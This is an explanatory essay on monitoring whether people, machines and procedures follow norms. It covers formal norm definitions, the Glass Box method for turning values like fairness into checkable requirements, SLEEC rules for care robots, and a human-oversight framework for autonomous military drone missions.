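# Monitoring whether people, machines and procedures follow norms in sociotechnical systems

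## Norms, monitors and systems of people and machines

Normative monitoring means observing behaviour and judging whether it follows stated norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit something. A speed camera does this in a simple form. Monitoring is harder when the behaviour comes from a sociotechnical system, a set of people, organisations and machines that do a job together. Different norms apply to different parts of the system, and one part can follow all its norms while another breaks one of its own.

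*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) models the planning and review of a military surveillance flight by a drone that has no contact with its operator while in the air. Under three norms for the route, the drone must stay inside its Area of Operation, must not cross a Restricted Operating Zone, and must avoid an electronic warfare threat. The mission also needs approval before anyone requests a drone for it.

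Suppose the drone flies its planned route exactly and breaks none of the three route norms, but nobody approved the mission. A check of the aircraft alone would compare its position log with the route norms and find nothing wrong, because the log would look the same with or without approval. People give approval before take-off, so any evidence that it was missing would be in other records, such as the planning file or the messages between the operator and the approving officer.

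### People, organisations and the software that acts for them

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, divides such a system into principals, which are people and organisations, and agents, which are the software that helps them. Much of the neighbouring literature uses "agent" more loosely, for anything that reasons and acts on its own, including a person or a firm. In the drone case, the operator, the approving officer and their unit are principals, and the planning and flight software are technical components.

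Singh's fullest example in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* is the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories, teachers and individual researchers share underwater vehicles, buoys and datasets. Singh treats each norm in the project as a relation between two principals within an organisation, so equipment such as a buoy has no obligations. For example, a researcher who borrows an instrument commits to its owner to return it within an hour of being asked.

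That gives two roles that are easy to confuse. The norm addressee is the person or organisation that has to follow the norm and can be held accountable for doing so. The monitored subject is whatever a monitor checks, which may be a machine, a person or, more contentiously, a procedure as people carried it out. When a monitor checks whether a drone stayed out of a restricted zone, the drone is the monitored subject, but the addressee is the operator or the unit, because nobody can hold a drone accountable.

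AI agents complicate this division somewhat. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) models a software team in which human developers and AI agents are subject to shared norms and make explicit commitments to one another, which makes the software itself a party to norms. Singh objects to treating software and people alike in this way. Singh's university lecture slides, *Norms and Organizations* (2025), list "devices and software on par with social entities" among the habits of current AI research that neglect autonomy and norms. A monitor can check an AI agent's behaviour on either view, so the dispute matters less for monitoring than for deciding who must answer for a violation.

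Singh describes systems of autonomous peers, where no party has authority over another, and contrasts their self-governance with top-down management. This does not fit the drone, which operates under a military chain of command. It is therefore better to define a sociotechnical system more broadly, as people, organisations and technical components whose joint behaviour produces an outcome. Singh's point that principals can always depart from the norms is still worth keeping, because it applies to subordinates as well as peers.

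### What counts as a norm

Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, gives a definition exact enough for a program to apply. The example is a smart home where residents may do anything by default, and where obligations and prohibitions mark the exceptions. A norm has four parts:

$$\langle deon,\ target,\ activ,\ expir \rangle$$

The first is the type, either obligation ($O$) or prohibition ($F$). The second is the action concerned, and the last two are the conditions under which the norm comes into force and lapses. A rule against opening a window while the air conditioner runs becomes

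$$\langle F,\ open,\ \{onAC\},\ \{\neg onAC\} \rangle$$

Anyone who opens the window while the prohibition is in force violates it. Someone violates an obligation by not performing the required action before the norm expires.

The approval rule for the drone has the same form, $\langle F, launch, \{\neg approved\}, \{approved\} \rangle$. To apply this norm, a monitor must establish that a launch took place and that the mission had no approval at the time. Checking the aircraft is not enough, because it can supply only the first fact.

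Permission takes more care because systems differ on whether an action is allowed when no norm mentions it. In Criado's smart home, whatever no norm forbids is allowed, so the unapproved flight would be a violation only if a norm explicitly prohibited it. Under Singh's stricter default, principals should act only when they have authorisation and no norm prohibits the action. Each authorisation in Singh's model has a condition and an action, and performing the action while the condition is false is a violation. Military flights seem closer to Singh's default than to Criado's. Two monitors with the same evidence could therefore disagree about the same flight merely because their designers chose different defaults.

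Singh also distinguishes permission from power, which is the ability to bring something about. A system administrator in the ocean project has the power to admit new members by creating accounts, but is not permitted to create one without approval from the membership department. An account created without approval still works, although the organisation may later revoke it and sanction the administrator. A drone operator who can launch without approval is in a similar position, except that nobody can undo a flight.

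All of these norms are prescriptive, meaning they concern what people should do. The word "norm" also has a descriptive sense, which refers to what people usually do, and the two can conflict. If most crews at a base launch before their approval arrives, early launching is the descriptive norm there but violates the prescriptive one. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) uses both senses to explain how communities adopt norms, the prescriptive where formal documents govern from the top and the descriptive where conventions grow out of local practice. In monitoring, however, confusing the two causes errors. Anomaly detection, a technique from computer security, builds a model of normal behaviour and treats departures from it as problems. A detector trained on that base's records would probably accept an unapproved flight and flag a crew that waited for approval.

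Prescriptive norms differ in their source and in who monitors them. In *Monitoring norms*, a 2018 survey that ranges from sociology to software engineering, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith distinguish four types.

| Type of norm | Origin | Who monitors | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Design or legislation | Institutions, or agents with powers from society | Administrative or financial |
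| Social | Culture | Peers and society | Stigma, loss of reputation |
| Moral | Design or a person's own reasoning | A background mental process | Effects on happiness and self-esteem |
| Rational | Mental processes | The agent or a group of agents | Varies |

A traffic law is a legal norm. An unspoken understanding about how much work a colleague should do is a social norm, and others may criticise or avoid people who do too much or too little. People hold themselves to moral norms, so these norms need no authority behind them. Rational norms, such as the axioms of logic, matter little for the drone.

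The approval rule is closest to a legal norm, even if no parliament passed it, because an institution designed it, wrote it down and can punish a breach. That makes it comparatively easy to monitor from outside. A crew member's private conviction that surveillance of a village is wrong would be a moral norm, and an outside monitor could see at most what the crew member did about it.

### Verdicts, traces and black boxes

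Adherence is behaviour in accordance with a norm, whatever the motive or outcome. The word is more neutral than "compliance", which, as Dastani and colleagues point out, can mean in social psychology that someone goes along in public while disagreeing in private. An officer who thinks the approval rule is pointless but follows it anyway adheres to it.

A violation is behaviour that departs from an applicable norm, whether or not it causes harm or anyone is to blame. The unapproved flight was a violation even though it went well. Singh describes a researcher in the ocean project who breaks an agreement by telling the press about a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of a bay. This is still a violation, although the project's sanctioning process absolves the researcher because the disclosure was necessary to protect public health.

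The monitor is the person, program or body that observes behaviour and gives the verdict. It examines a trace, which is a time-ordered record of events or states. A full trace for the drone would include the mission plan, the weather check, the approval, the request for a drone, the take-off, the series of positions and the landing. The drone's own log covers only the part from take-off to landing.

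A monitor can do all this without looking inside what it monitors. A black box is a component with inputs and outputs that an observer can see, and inner workings that the observer cannot see or does not use. Verdiesen and colleagues treat the drone as a black box, partly because manufacturers often keep their software closed and partly because the people who rely on the monitoring may lack the training to follow the drone's internal logic. A human operator is also a black box, in the sense that an observer can see the operator's signature on a form but not the reasoning behind it.

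### Monitoring, enforcement, regimentation and norm-setting

Recording that a surveillance flight lacked approval is monitoring. Disciplining the operator afterwards is enforcement, a response to a violation. Designing the launch software so that the engine won't start without an approval code is regimentation, which makes the violation impossible. Deciding whether surveillance flights should need approval at all is norm-setting. Writers on the subject often treat several of these together, which causes much confusion.

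*Monitoring and Intervention* (Johnson, Tucker and Wang, 2018) separates monitoring from enforcement most sharply. In its framework, a monitor only produces records. Each record has the form $(e, \chi, P, j)$, where $e$ is the monitored entity, $\chi$ its relevant characteristics, $P$ the attribute the monitor looked for and $j$ the judgement. The judgement can be true or false, or a grade on a scale such as green, yellow and red. A separate rule then determines whether the judgement triggers an action.

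The case study is the electronic tagging of offenders. A court orders an offender to stay at home from seven in the evening until seven in the morning, and the monitoring is done by a sensor in the house that registers whether the tag on the offender's wrist or ankle is in range. If the tag goes out of range, staff typically contact the offender for an explanation, and a significant violation can end in a return to prison. The monitored entity in the model is the tag, but the behaviour at issue is the offender's, so the reliability of the verdict depends on the lock that keeps the tag on.

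Norms can enforce other norms. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives the example of a passenger who boards a train without a ticket and should then pay a fine. If the passenger refuses to pay, a guard should remove them from the train. Passengers can still board without a ticket, but these further norms give them a reason not to.

Regimentation makes it impossible to violate a norm. In Criado's smart home, it would mean locking the windows whenever the air conditioner is on. Singh describes a car insurer that wants to approve any replacement part costing more than $500. Software could block such orders until the insurer approves them, but then a mechanic who urgently needs a part has to wait. *Governing Governance* raises the same objection with a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. Designers rarely foresee every exception,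 and regimentation also blocks the ones they didn't foresee.

Designers cannot make every norm impossible to violate. A borrower in the ocean project has physical control of the instrument and can change its firmware, whatever the project's software allows. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) adds that when a norm concerns a physical state, a designer can block the commands that would violate it but cannot rule out the violation itself. For instance, flight software might reject every route through a restricted zone, but a strong wind could still carry the drone into it.

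The meaning of "enforcement" is not quite settled. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) counts regimentation as one form of enforcement, whereas *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) uses the word only for what happens after a monitor has detected a violation or a fulfilment. The narrower usage is more helpful because only enforcement in that sense depends on a monitor's verdict. Singh's slides go further and state that a norm "must be violable". If a lock prevents every violation, a monitor has nothing to find, and the remaining question is the engineering one of whether the lock works.

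Norm-setting is separate from all three. In one of Singh's scenarios, two affiliated laboratories are sharing resources when one learns that the other has hired a researcher with a history of controversy over premature publication. The two then change their agreement to forbid either side from publishing joint results alone. This changes what will count as a violation, although nobody has violated anything. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a design for supervising software agents in which one component monitors and sanctions, while the decision about which norms to revise is made elsewhere. Monitoring can inform that decision but doesn't settle it, because a record of crews launching without approval every week could reflect careless crews or a bad rule.

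### Four questions to ask of any monitoring scheme

Dastani and colleagues define norm monitoring as determining whether an individual behaves as a norm leads others to expect. They organise the field around four questions: why monitor, what is monitored, who monitors, and how.

They answer the first by saying that accountability, enforcement, regulation and sanctioning all depend on monitoring. They add that autonomy creates the need for monitoring, since a designer who could prevent every violation would not have to look for any. But being necessary does not make monitoring sufficient. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that norms and commitments cover only part of what accountability requires.

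*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* distinguishes monitoring by participants in an interaction, or by bystanders, from monitoring by their shared infrastructure. The first arrangement leaves the monitoring to whoever programs each agent. A participant can also monitor itself, as the AI agents in the software-team model do when they discard plans that would break a norm and then watch their own actions for violations. For the drone, self-monitoring would mean that the operator who skipped the approval also reports on the omission.

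Some monitoring schemes use one central observer, while others use several that share their observations. Many have to work with incomplete information. The most closely related technique is runtime verification, in which software checks a running program against a formal specification.

The survey's definition refers to an individual as what is monitored, which makes it harder to apply to procedures. An operator is an individual, and a drone can be treated as one, but an approval procedure involves several people. If two officers each believed that the other had signed off the mission, it would be hard to name the individual whose behaviour a monitor should mark as the violation, although the flight had clearly gone ahead without approval.

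## Turning a value into a requirement that can be checked

The drone's approval rule is concrete enough for a monitor to apply, but values such as fairness and privacy are too abstract. Before anyone can check a bank's records for fairness, someone has to decide what fairness requires of that bank. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for making such decisions explicit.

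The Glass Box approach has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements on a system's inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, a monitor checks whether the system meets those requirements. The requirements are the "glass box", and because they cover only inputs and outputs, the monitor doesn't need access to the system's internal workings.

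### From value to norm to requirement

The paper's example is a bank that uses an AI system to decide on mortgages. The first step in interpretation is to ask what fairness means in this context, and there are at least three views. Fairness between the bank and the customer means that the bank doesn't run a high risk of losing its money, and that customers who can afford a mortgage get one. Fairness between customers means that people in comparable situations get the same decision. Fairness over time means that the bank doesn't drastically change its policy overnight.

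People then choose norms to support each view. Aler Tubella and colleagues offer the following as illustrations and do not defend the exact figures.

| View of fairness | Norm |
|---|---|
| Between bank and customer | Grant the mortgage if the loan is below 70% of the property's execution value |
| Between bank and customer | Grant the mortgage if monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income |
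| Between customers | Give the same decision to customers in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by at most 100 dollars, on loans that differ by at most 5,000 dollars |

The execution value is roughly what the bank would get by selling the property after a default. At 70%, it could pay the costs of the sale and still recover its loan.

The last step turns each norm into a requirement on inputs and outputs. For the 30% norm, the inputs are the monthly payment and the expected income, and the output is the decision. The requirement is that the system never refuses an application when the payment is below 30% of income. The system may still lend when the payment is above 30%, for example to a high earner who would have plenty left after paying.

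Every step involves choices that favour some people over others. If the bank looks at expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours customers with permanent jobs over those with temporary ones. Values can also conflict. Suppose a couple expecting a child plans to work part-time, which would cut their income to 75% of its present level. The bank would like to know this, but the couple may regard it as private. One compromise is a norm that requires customers to give the bank the same information they give the tax agency, and no more.

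Two relations connect the levels of this hierarchy. "X counts as Y in context C" defines what a value or an abstract norm amounts to in a particular setting. For example, following the lending norms counts as fairness in mortgage decisions. "X is done for the sake of Y" links a requirement to the norm or value it serves, but people can do something for the sake of a goal without achieving it. A bank might publish its lending criteria for the sake of fairness and still lend unfairly. A counts-as statement is stronger because it means X is enough for Y in that context, so showing that X holds can support the conclusion that the value has been met.

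### How a verdict travels up the hierarchy

*The Glass Box Approach* (Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2019) formalises the hierarchy with a counts-as operator. Observations determine whether simple statements, such as "the bank granted this loan", are true or false. A program can then compute from those truth values which norms the system followed, and from the norms which values it adhered to in each context.

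The logician Grossi, whose work *Governance by Glass-Box* draws on, gives contexts an exact meaning. Each context $C$ picks out a set of possible situations, and $[C]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in all of them. "X counts as Y in context C" can then be written as

$$[C](X \rightarrow Y)$$

In the mortgage example, let $p$ mean that payments are below 30% of income, $v$ that the loan is below 70% of the execution value, and $g$ that the bank grants the loan. The two lending norms are $p \rightarrow g$ and $v \rightarrow g$. If following both counts as fairness between bank and customer ($F$) in the mortgage context $M$, then

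$$[M]\big(((p \rightarrow g) \land (v \rightarrow g)) \rightarrow F\big)$$

For example, a customer with an expected income of 3,000 dollars a month wants to borrow 140,000 dollars against an execution value of 250,000 dollars, and would pay 800 dollars a month. The payments are 27% of income and the loan is 56% of the value, so $p$ and $v$ are both true. If the bank grants the loan, both norms hold and $F$ follows.

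If the bank refuses, it violates both norms, but the formula cannot be used to determine whether the refusal was fair, because it makes the norms sufficient for fairness but not necessary. To conclude that the refusal was unfair, a monitor also needs the converse, that a bank is fair in this context only if it follows both norms. The designers of a Glass Box therefore have to defend both the formula and its converse if they want to detect violations of a value as well as adherence to it.

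This formula can only be true or false, whereas the RAIN framework in *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum, 2022) scores violations by how serious they are. Each category of norms gets the worst score within it, so a company can't make up for a major failure by doing well on something less relevant.

### Why some norms cost more to check

*Governance by Glass-Box* takes two conditions for an enforceable norm from earlier research on software agents. The norm must be verifiable, so that a machine can check, with the time and resources available, whether the system followed it. It must also be computationally tractable, so that the machine can do this check quickly and with little computation at any moment.

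The 30% norm meets both conditions. A monitor needs only the payment, income and decision from one application, and has to do a single division.

Checking the norm about similar customers requires data on many applicants over some period and region. Comparing every decision with every other would take almost 50 million comparisons for 10,000 decisions. Sorting applicants by age and income would remove most of these comparisons, but the monitor would still need everyone's records. Its verdicts would also stay provisional, because a bank that refuses one customer today can break the norm next week by accepting a similar customer. It would then be unclear which decision was wrong.

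Building a system that tends to follow this norm is easier than checking that it always does. A neural network that learns from a bank's past decisions may treat similar cases alike, but it is difficult to monitor whether it ever deviates by more than a set percentage.

Checking only the decisions that somebody disputes can save money. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) propose this for automated decisions in *Contestable Black Boxes*, using Lufthansa as their example. The airline's pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority cleared Lufthansa, partly because the prices in each fare tier were comparable with those of previous years.

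A program cannot check "comparable" until someone defines it. The paper suggests that a tier's prices should differ by no more than 30% from the average for the same tier, route and day over the previous five years. A program can check this if the airline keeps its records, but the choice of limit matters a great deal. An airline that had been charging exactly its five-year average could raise prices in every tier by 30% and still pass.

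### Whether staying in the box guarantees the value

According to the abstract of *Governance by Glass-Box*, if inputs and outputs stay within the box, "we can guarantee that the system adheres to the value". That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The translation is complete, so that meeting the requirements is enough for the norms and following the norms is enough for the value.
2. The context is right, so that the system is working in the circumstances that the translation assumed.
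3. The observations are sufficient, so that the monitor has accurate data on everything the requirements mention.

The conclusion follows if all three are true, but each is hard to establish.

The mortgage norms in the table do not fully translate fairness. Two of them require the bank to grant a loan in certain cases, but none requires it to refuse one. A system that approved every application would follow both lending norms, treat similar customers alike and never change its policy. It would also expose the bank to the high risk of loss that fairness was supposed to prevent. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that many more norms could be added, and an obvious one would be a limit on risky lending. However, their method includes no test for when the list is long enough.

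The norms can also require too much when combined. Suppose a customer who earns 3,000 dollars a month would pay 890 a month on a loan. That is just under 30% of income, so the bank must lend. A second customer of the same age wants the same loan but earns 2,950. The payments would be just over 30%, but the two customers count as similar, so the bank must lend to the second as well. It must then also lend to a third customer who earns 2,860, because the third is similar to the second, and so on. With enough applicants at closely spaced incomes, the bank could not refuse this loan to anyone in the age bracket.

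Brännström and colleagues also point out that experts have to interpret a value again for each application and may reach different results. The same system could then meet one team's definition of fairness but not another's. RAIN tries to reduce this variation with a reusable collection of norms, each connecting a value, a group of people and a feature of the technology. *Contestable Black Boxes* recommends asking regulators to approve the norms in advance, so that proof of adherence is enough to dismiss a complaint. This approval can make a translation complete for legal purposes, but it doesn't show that the resulting decisions are fair.

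The context can change while the system stays the same. For example, a norm might cap mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. When that rate is 4%, the cap is 6%, but when it falls to zero, lenders can't charge any interest. A cap set two percentage points above the central bank's rate would still work, but it may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

The difficulty with observations arises for the couple expecting a child because a norm that protects one value removes the evidence needed to check another. If their payments are 28% of their present income, they will be about 37% once that income falls to three quarters of its present level. The 30% norm refers to expected income, but the bank can't learn of the couple's plans under the privacy norm. A monitor with only the bank's data would therefore conclude that the bank had to grant the loan.

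Brännström and colleagues also object that a focus on measurable requirements limits the Glass Box to technical compliance, although AI systems are sociotechnical. Their own framework adds human assessments of matters such as organisation and documentation.

*Governance by Glass-Box* makes a weaker claim in its main text than in its abstract. When describing the observation stage, it says that compliance with the values "is approximated to the evaluation of the system" against the requirements. This claim is easier to defend, because a monitor can establish that a system met the listed requirements, but the conclusion that the system is fair is only as sound as the interpretation of fairness behind them. The interpretation is at least written down, so a customer who thinks 30% is the wrong figure knows what to dispute.

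### SLEEC rules: checking the translation itself

More recent work checks norms for faults before anyone relies on them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process. Developers list what the agent can do, elicit rules covering these five kinds of norm (SLEEC rules), check the rules for faults, build the agent and verify that it complies. If they cannot complete a stage even after revisiting the earlier ones, they cancel the project.

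One example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. To elicit rules, a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers and users chooses relevant principles and finds a practical proxy for each. For instance, assent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can detect it through voice recognition. Choosing a proxy is much like making a counts-as statement and carries the same risk of missing part of the value.

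Each rule states a trigger and a response, often with a time limit, and may have exceptions that begin with "unless". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gave such rules a precise logical meaning, so that standard software can reason with them. Exceptions can build on one another. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that supports diabetes patients in rehabilitation. Under one rule, the robot shows a resting patient the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, and if it has already done that, it asks what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. If several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority.

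Two rules for the home robot show how a conflict can arise:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds half a minute later. The smoke rule requires the robot to call within two minutes, but the fall rule forbids a call for four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues find this conflict with a model checker, a program that searches through the possible behaviours of a formal model. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict but protects autonomy less, because the fall rule then lets the robot call against the person's wishes after one minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept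 the four-minute ban in all other cases. People still have to decide which value gives way once the software has detected a conflict.

A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules together. It showed that the fall rule was too restrictive, because the robot would not call for help for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. The revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. To follow it, the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising a reply. Details like this are easy to lose in later steps. Calinescu and colleagues mention assent but not responsiveness when they describe the safeguard that would apply the revised rule in operation, so a programmer who followed that description literally would bring the fault back.

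LEGOS-SLEEC can also detect rules that are too weak to prevent a harm. This is the closest thing here to a test of whether a translation is complete, but it covers only the harms people have thought to list. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the tool to find a conflict that appears only when circumstances change. A patient switches to a more limited form of consent while the system is tracking the patient's vital signs outdoors. The new consent forbids the tracking, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient's health, so the controller gets stuck. The tool identifies the rules responsible, so developers can trace the conflict to the values behind those rules.

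In the final stage, software checks a formal model of the agent against the rules. In the example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers designed the home robot to give its current task priority over an emergency. The verification tool produces a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and five minutes pass before it calls for help. This breaks the four-minute limit, so the engineers must change the design.

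De Sanctis and colleagues apply their rules while the robot is running. Their software watches the robot and changes its behaviour when necessary, so it is closer to regimentation than to monitoring. In simulation and in tests on a real robot, it enforced the rules with negligible delay.

These methods can expose faults in the rules and in the design, but a verdict about the robot still depends on what it detects. If its voice recognition mistakes a groan for assent, it can follow the fall rule as written and still override the person's wishes. The rules also cover only what the robot does. The rehabilitation robot must alert a nurse when a patient has a physical problem, but its rules cannot make the nurse respond.

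## Monitoring an autonomous drone flight together with its operator

The original Glass Box covers only the inputs and outputs of a technical system. Verdiesen and colleagues extend it to the people around that system by treating a drone flight as one process that includes planning, approval and review. Requirements can then cover what the operator does as well as where the drone flies. Verdiesen (2024) develops the idea in a doctoral dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which also deals with armed drones.

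### Two gaps in control

Both works use the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid with three layers and three phases. The technical layer concerns the machine, the sociotechnical layer the people who operate it, and the governance layer the institutions that supervise them. The phases are before, during and after deployment. Each of the nine cells should contain some means of control. Verdiesen fills them with instruments that apply to the Dutch armed forces:

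| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
| Sociotechnical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control setting | Guidance system of a missile | Battle damage assessment |

The cells depend on one another. For example, the mission mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine how crews may set their weapons. After an attack, the damage assessment is used in the after-action report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor.

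An autonomous weapon leaves two gaps in the middle column. In the sociotechnical layer, nobody has ongoing control. People still choose the goal, but the machine selects the actions to reach it, so nobody can control the release of a weapon during a mission as a forward air controller can. In the governance layer, no independent institution oversees the weapon while it operates. The targeting process, a six-phase cycle for planning and assessing attacks, takes place during this period, but the armed forces run it themselves.

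The governance gap also exists with conventional weapons, because the targeting process has no independent monitor in either case, and autonomy adds only the loss of ongoing control.

Verdiesen and colleagues propose to fill both gaps with the Glass Box. They place interpretation before deployment and observation during it, and add a review stage afterwards. In their drone example, however, nobody checks the route until the drone has landed, so the check provides evidence about the flight but doesn't restore control during it.

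### Three design choices

Verdiesen and colleagues apply norms to the operator because they want to preserve human accountability, and the drone's behaviour alone cannot show whether people exercised any oversight. These norms can cover pre-flight safety checks, authorisation, and human review of the data the drone collects. Verdiesen and colleagues recommend that operators, lawyers and everyone else involved in the deployment help write them.

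The monitors treat the drone as a black box, so they need neither access to its software nor the training to understand it. The same checks work whatever AI techniques the drone uses. The disadvantage is that a monitor can establish that the drone entered a restricted zone but may be unable to explain why.

They place the checks before and after the flight because they assume that the drone and its operator have no contact in the air. Contact might be impossible because communications fail, an enemy jams them, or the operator is unprepared. They accept that the norms could also cover behaviour during the flight if contact is possible.

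When a drone loses contact, people on the ground cannot learn about a violation or intervene, but software on the drone could still check its position. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) describes a monitor that runs on a drone and receives the drone's latitude and longitude from a satellite navigation sensor. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a similar monitor that checks whether a drone stays inside a geofence, a virtual boundary.

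Both of those monitors report to a pilot during the flight. A drone out of contact with its pilot could instead store the verdicts until it landed, or respond in a preset way, such as turning back. The monitor would need only position data, so the inner workings of the rest of the drone could remain unknown.

### The mission as a Coloured Petri Net

Verdiesen and colleagues model the procedure as a Coloured Petri Net. A Petri net is a diagram of the states in a process and the events that lead from one state to another. Tokens mark the current state. Each event removes tokens from the states before it and adds tokens to the states after it. In a coloured net, tokens can also carry data, such as the identity of a mission.

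The model draws on conversations with experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and on a US military handbook about unmanned aircraft. For the dissertation, Verdiesen also interviewed a researcher at the Netherlands aerospace centre and two operators from the air force's drone squadron.

The part of the net that covers planning has these steps:

1. Check that a map is available, and request one if it isn't.
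2. Check the weather, because the camera cannot record images in bad conditions. If the weather is unsuitable, replan the mission.
3. Check the criteria for the three route norms, which concern the Area of Operation, the Restricted Operating Zone and the electronic warfare threat. If information is missing, such as the boundaries of the area, request it.
4. Calculate the flight path.
5. Seek approval. If the answer is no, resolve the reason before continuing.
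6. Request a drone.
7. Fly the mission and return the drone to the pool.

After the flight, the net splits into two checks that can run at the same time. One compares the flight with the three route norms, and the other with the planned path. In the model, people do both checks by hand and record the results in a debrief report.

Suppose a crew has a map and good weather but doesn't know the boundaries of its Area of Operation. The token loops until someone supplies the boundaries, then moves on through route planning and approval. The drone flies its route and lands. An evaluator finds that it stayed inside the area, avoided the restricted zone and the electronic warfare threat, and followed the planned path. The debrief report records that the flight complied on every point.

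On a second mission, the preparation is the same but the drone cuts across a corner of the restricted zone. Nobody on the ground knows this at the time. After the drone lands, the evaluator compares the flight path with the zone's boundaries and records a violation in the debrief report. The mission still meets the other two norms. The route check also shows that the drone left its planned path.

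Doing both checks helps locate the fault. If the drone had followed its planned path into the restricted zone, the evaluator would look for a mistake in the plan or the map. Since it left the path, the cause is more likely the aircraft or the conditions it met, such as a strong wind. If a drone leaves its path without breaking any of the three norms, the report records a deviation but no violation of those norms.

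These verdicts are only as accurate as the flight record. Electronic warfare can interfere with satellite navigation as well as communications, so the position data may be least reliable near the threat the drone is supposed to avoid.

The model is weaker at monitoring the operator. Verdiesen and colleagues list approval as something a monitor can check, but the evaluation after the flight covers only the route. In the planning part of the net, a refusal stops the mission until someone resolves the reason for it, so a simulated crew cannot ignore the refusal and launch.

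The net therefore describes the correct procedure without allowing for an unapproved flight. To detect one, a monitor would have to compare the real mission's records with the net. Conformance checking does this, and some of its methods also score how well the records fit. The evaluation would then need the planning file as well as the flight path.

It also matters who carries out the evaluation. Verdiesen and colleagues let an operator make some observations manually. If the same operator had planned the mission, they would be monitoring themselves.

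### How findings change the norms

The debrief report goes to the review stage, where a forum examines what happened. In Bovens's account of accountability, a forum is a body that can demand an explanation and pass judgement. Before the next deployment, the forum's findings should feed into the interpretation stage, where people can revise the values, norms or technical requirements.

Verdiesen illustrates this with an imagined case in which an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. The drone may fire if it identifies people who are aiming weapons at the soldiers as members of an opposing group with 99% confidence. It finds three people behind a rock, identifies two of them with 100% confidence and the third with 97%, and fires. A review later discovers that the software had used the group's average:

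$$\frac{100 + 100 + 97}{3} = 99$$

In the example, the drone met the requirement as engineers had written it, but did not reach 99% confidence for each person. A monitor applying the written requirement would have found nothing wrong. An outside audit committee found the mistake by examining the system's technical requirements. So explaining a violation can take more information than a monitor gets by treating the drone as a black box.

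Engineers then correct the requirement, and a committee reviews the weapon before anyone uses it again. Verdiesen suggests giving this review to the committees that carry out Article 36 reviews, which are legal reviews of new weapons under an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. At least nine countries, including the Netherlands, have a procedure for these reviews, but there is no standard process. Most reviews take place when a state develops or buys a weapon, so they would have to happen more often to address findings from individual missions.

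Similar feedback exists in military practice, but it can fail. Dutch forces can adjust their rules of engagement based on after-action reports, because the military controls both. But findings from post-mission reviews often don't reach the next mission mandate. Verdiesen suggests this is because the review is national, whereas the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

The dissertation is less clear about who should answer to the forum. When Verdiesen applies the framework to the surveillance flight, the drone appears as the actor whose conduct the debrief discusses. The actor should instead be a norm addressee, such as the approving officer, because the drone is only the monitored subject.

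### Asking experts about values

The 2021 study used norms from existing Dutch military rules and skipped the step of deciding which values the norms should serve. Verdiesen later studied that step with a method called value deliberation, in which participants rank options, discuss the values at stake and then rank the options again.

Verdiesen invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons, and 14 took part in two online sessions. They included military personnel, researchers, policymakers and people from industry and a non-governmental organisation. Only twelve sets of answers were usable, because one participant had not completed the first questionnaire before the session and another completed the second before the discussion.

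The scenario was again an armed drone protecting soldiers on a road. Participants ranked six options from most to least acceptable, with these combined results:

| Option | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise aimed weapons and only warn the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| Recognise aimed weapons and ask permission to fire | 2 | 2 |
| Also identify the people with 99% confidence and ask permission to fire | 3 | 3 |
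| Recognise aimed weapons and fire automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Also identify the people with 99% confidence and fire automatically | 5 | 4 |
| None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The only change in the ranking was that the two automatic-firing options swapped places. Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, sometimes without their noticing. The study provides little support for this, because it had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion, and most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. With twelve people, a few small changes could swap two neighbouring options.

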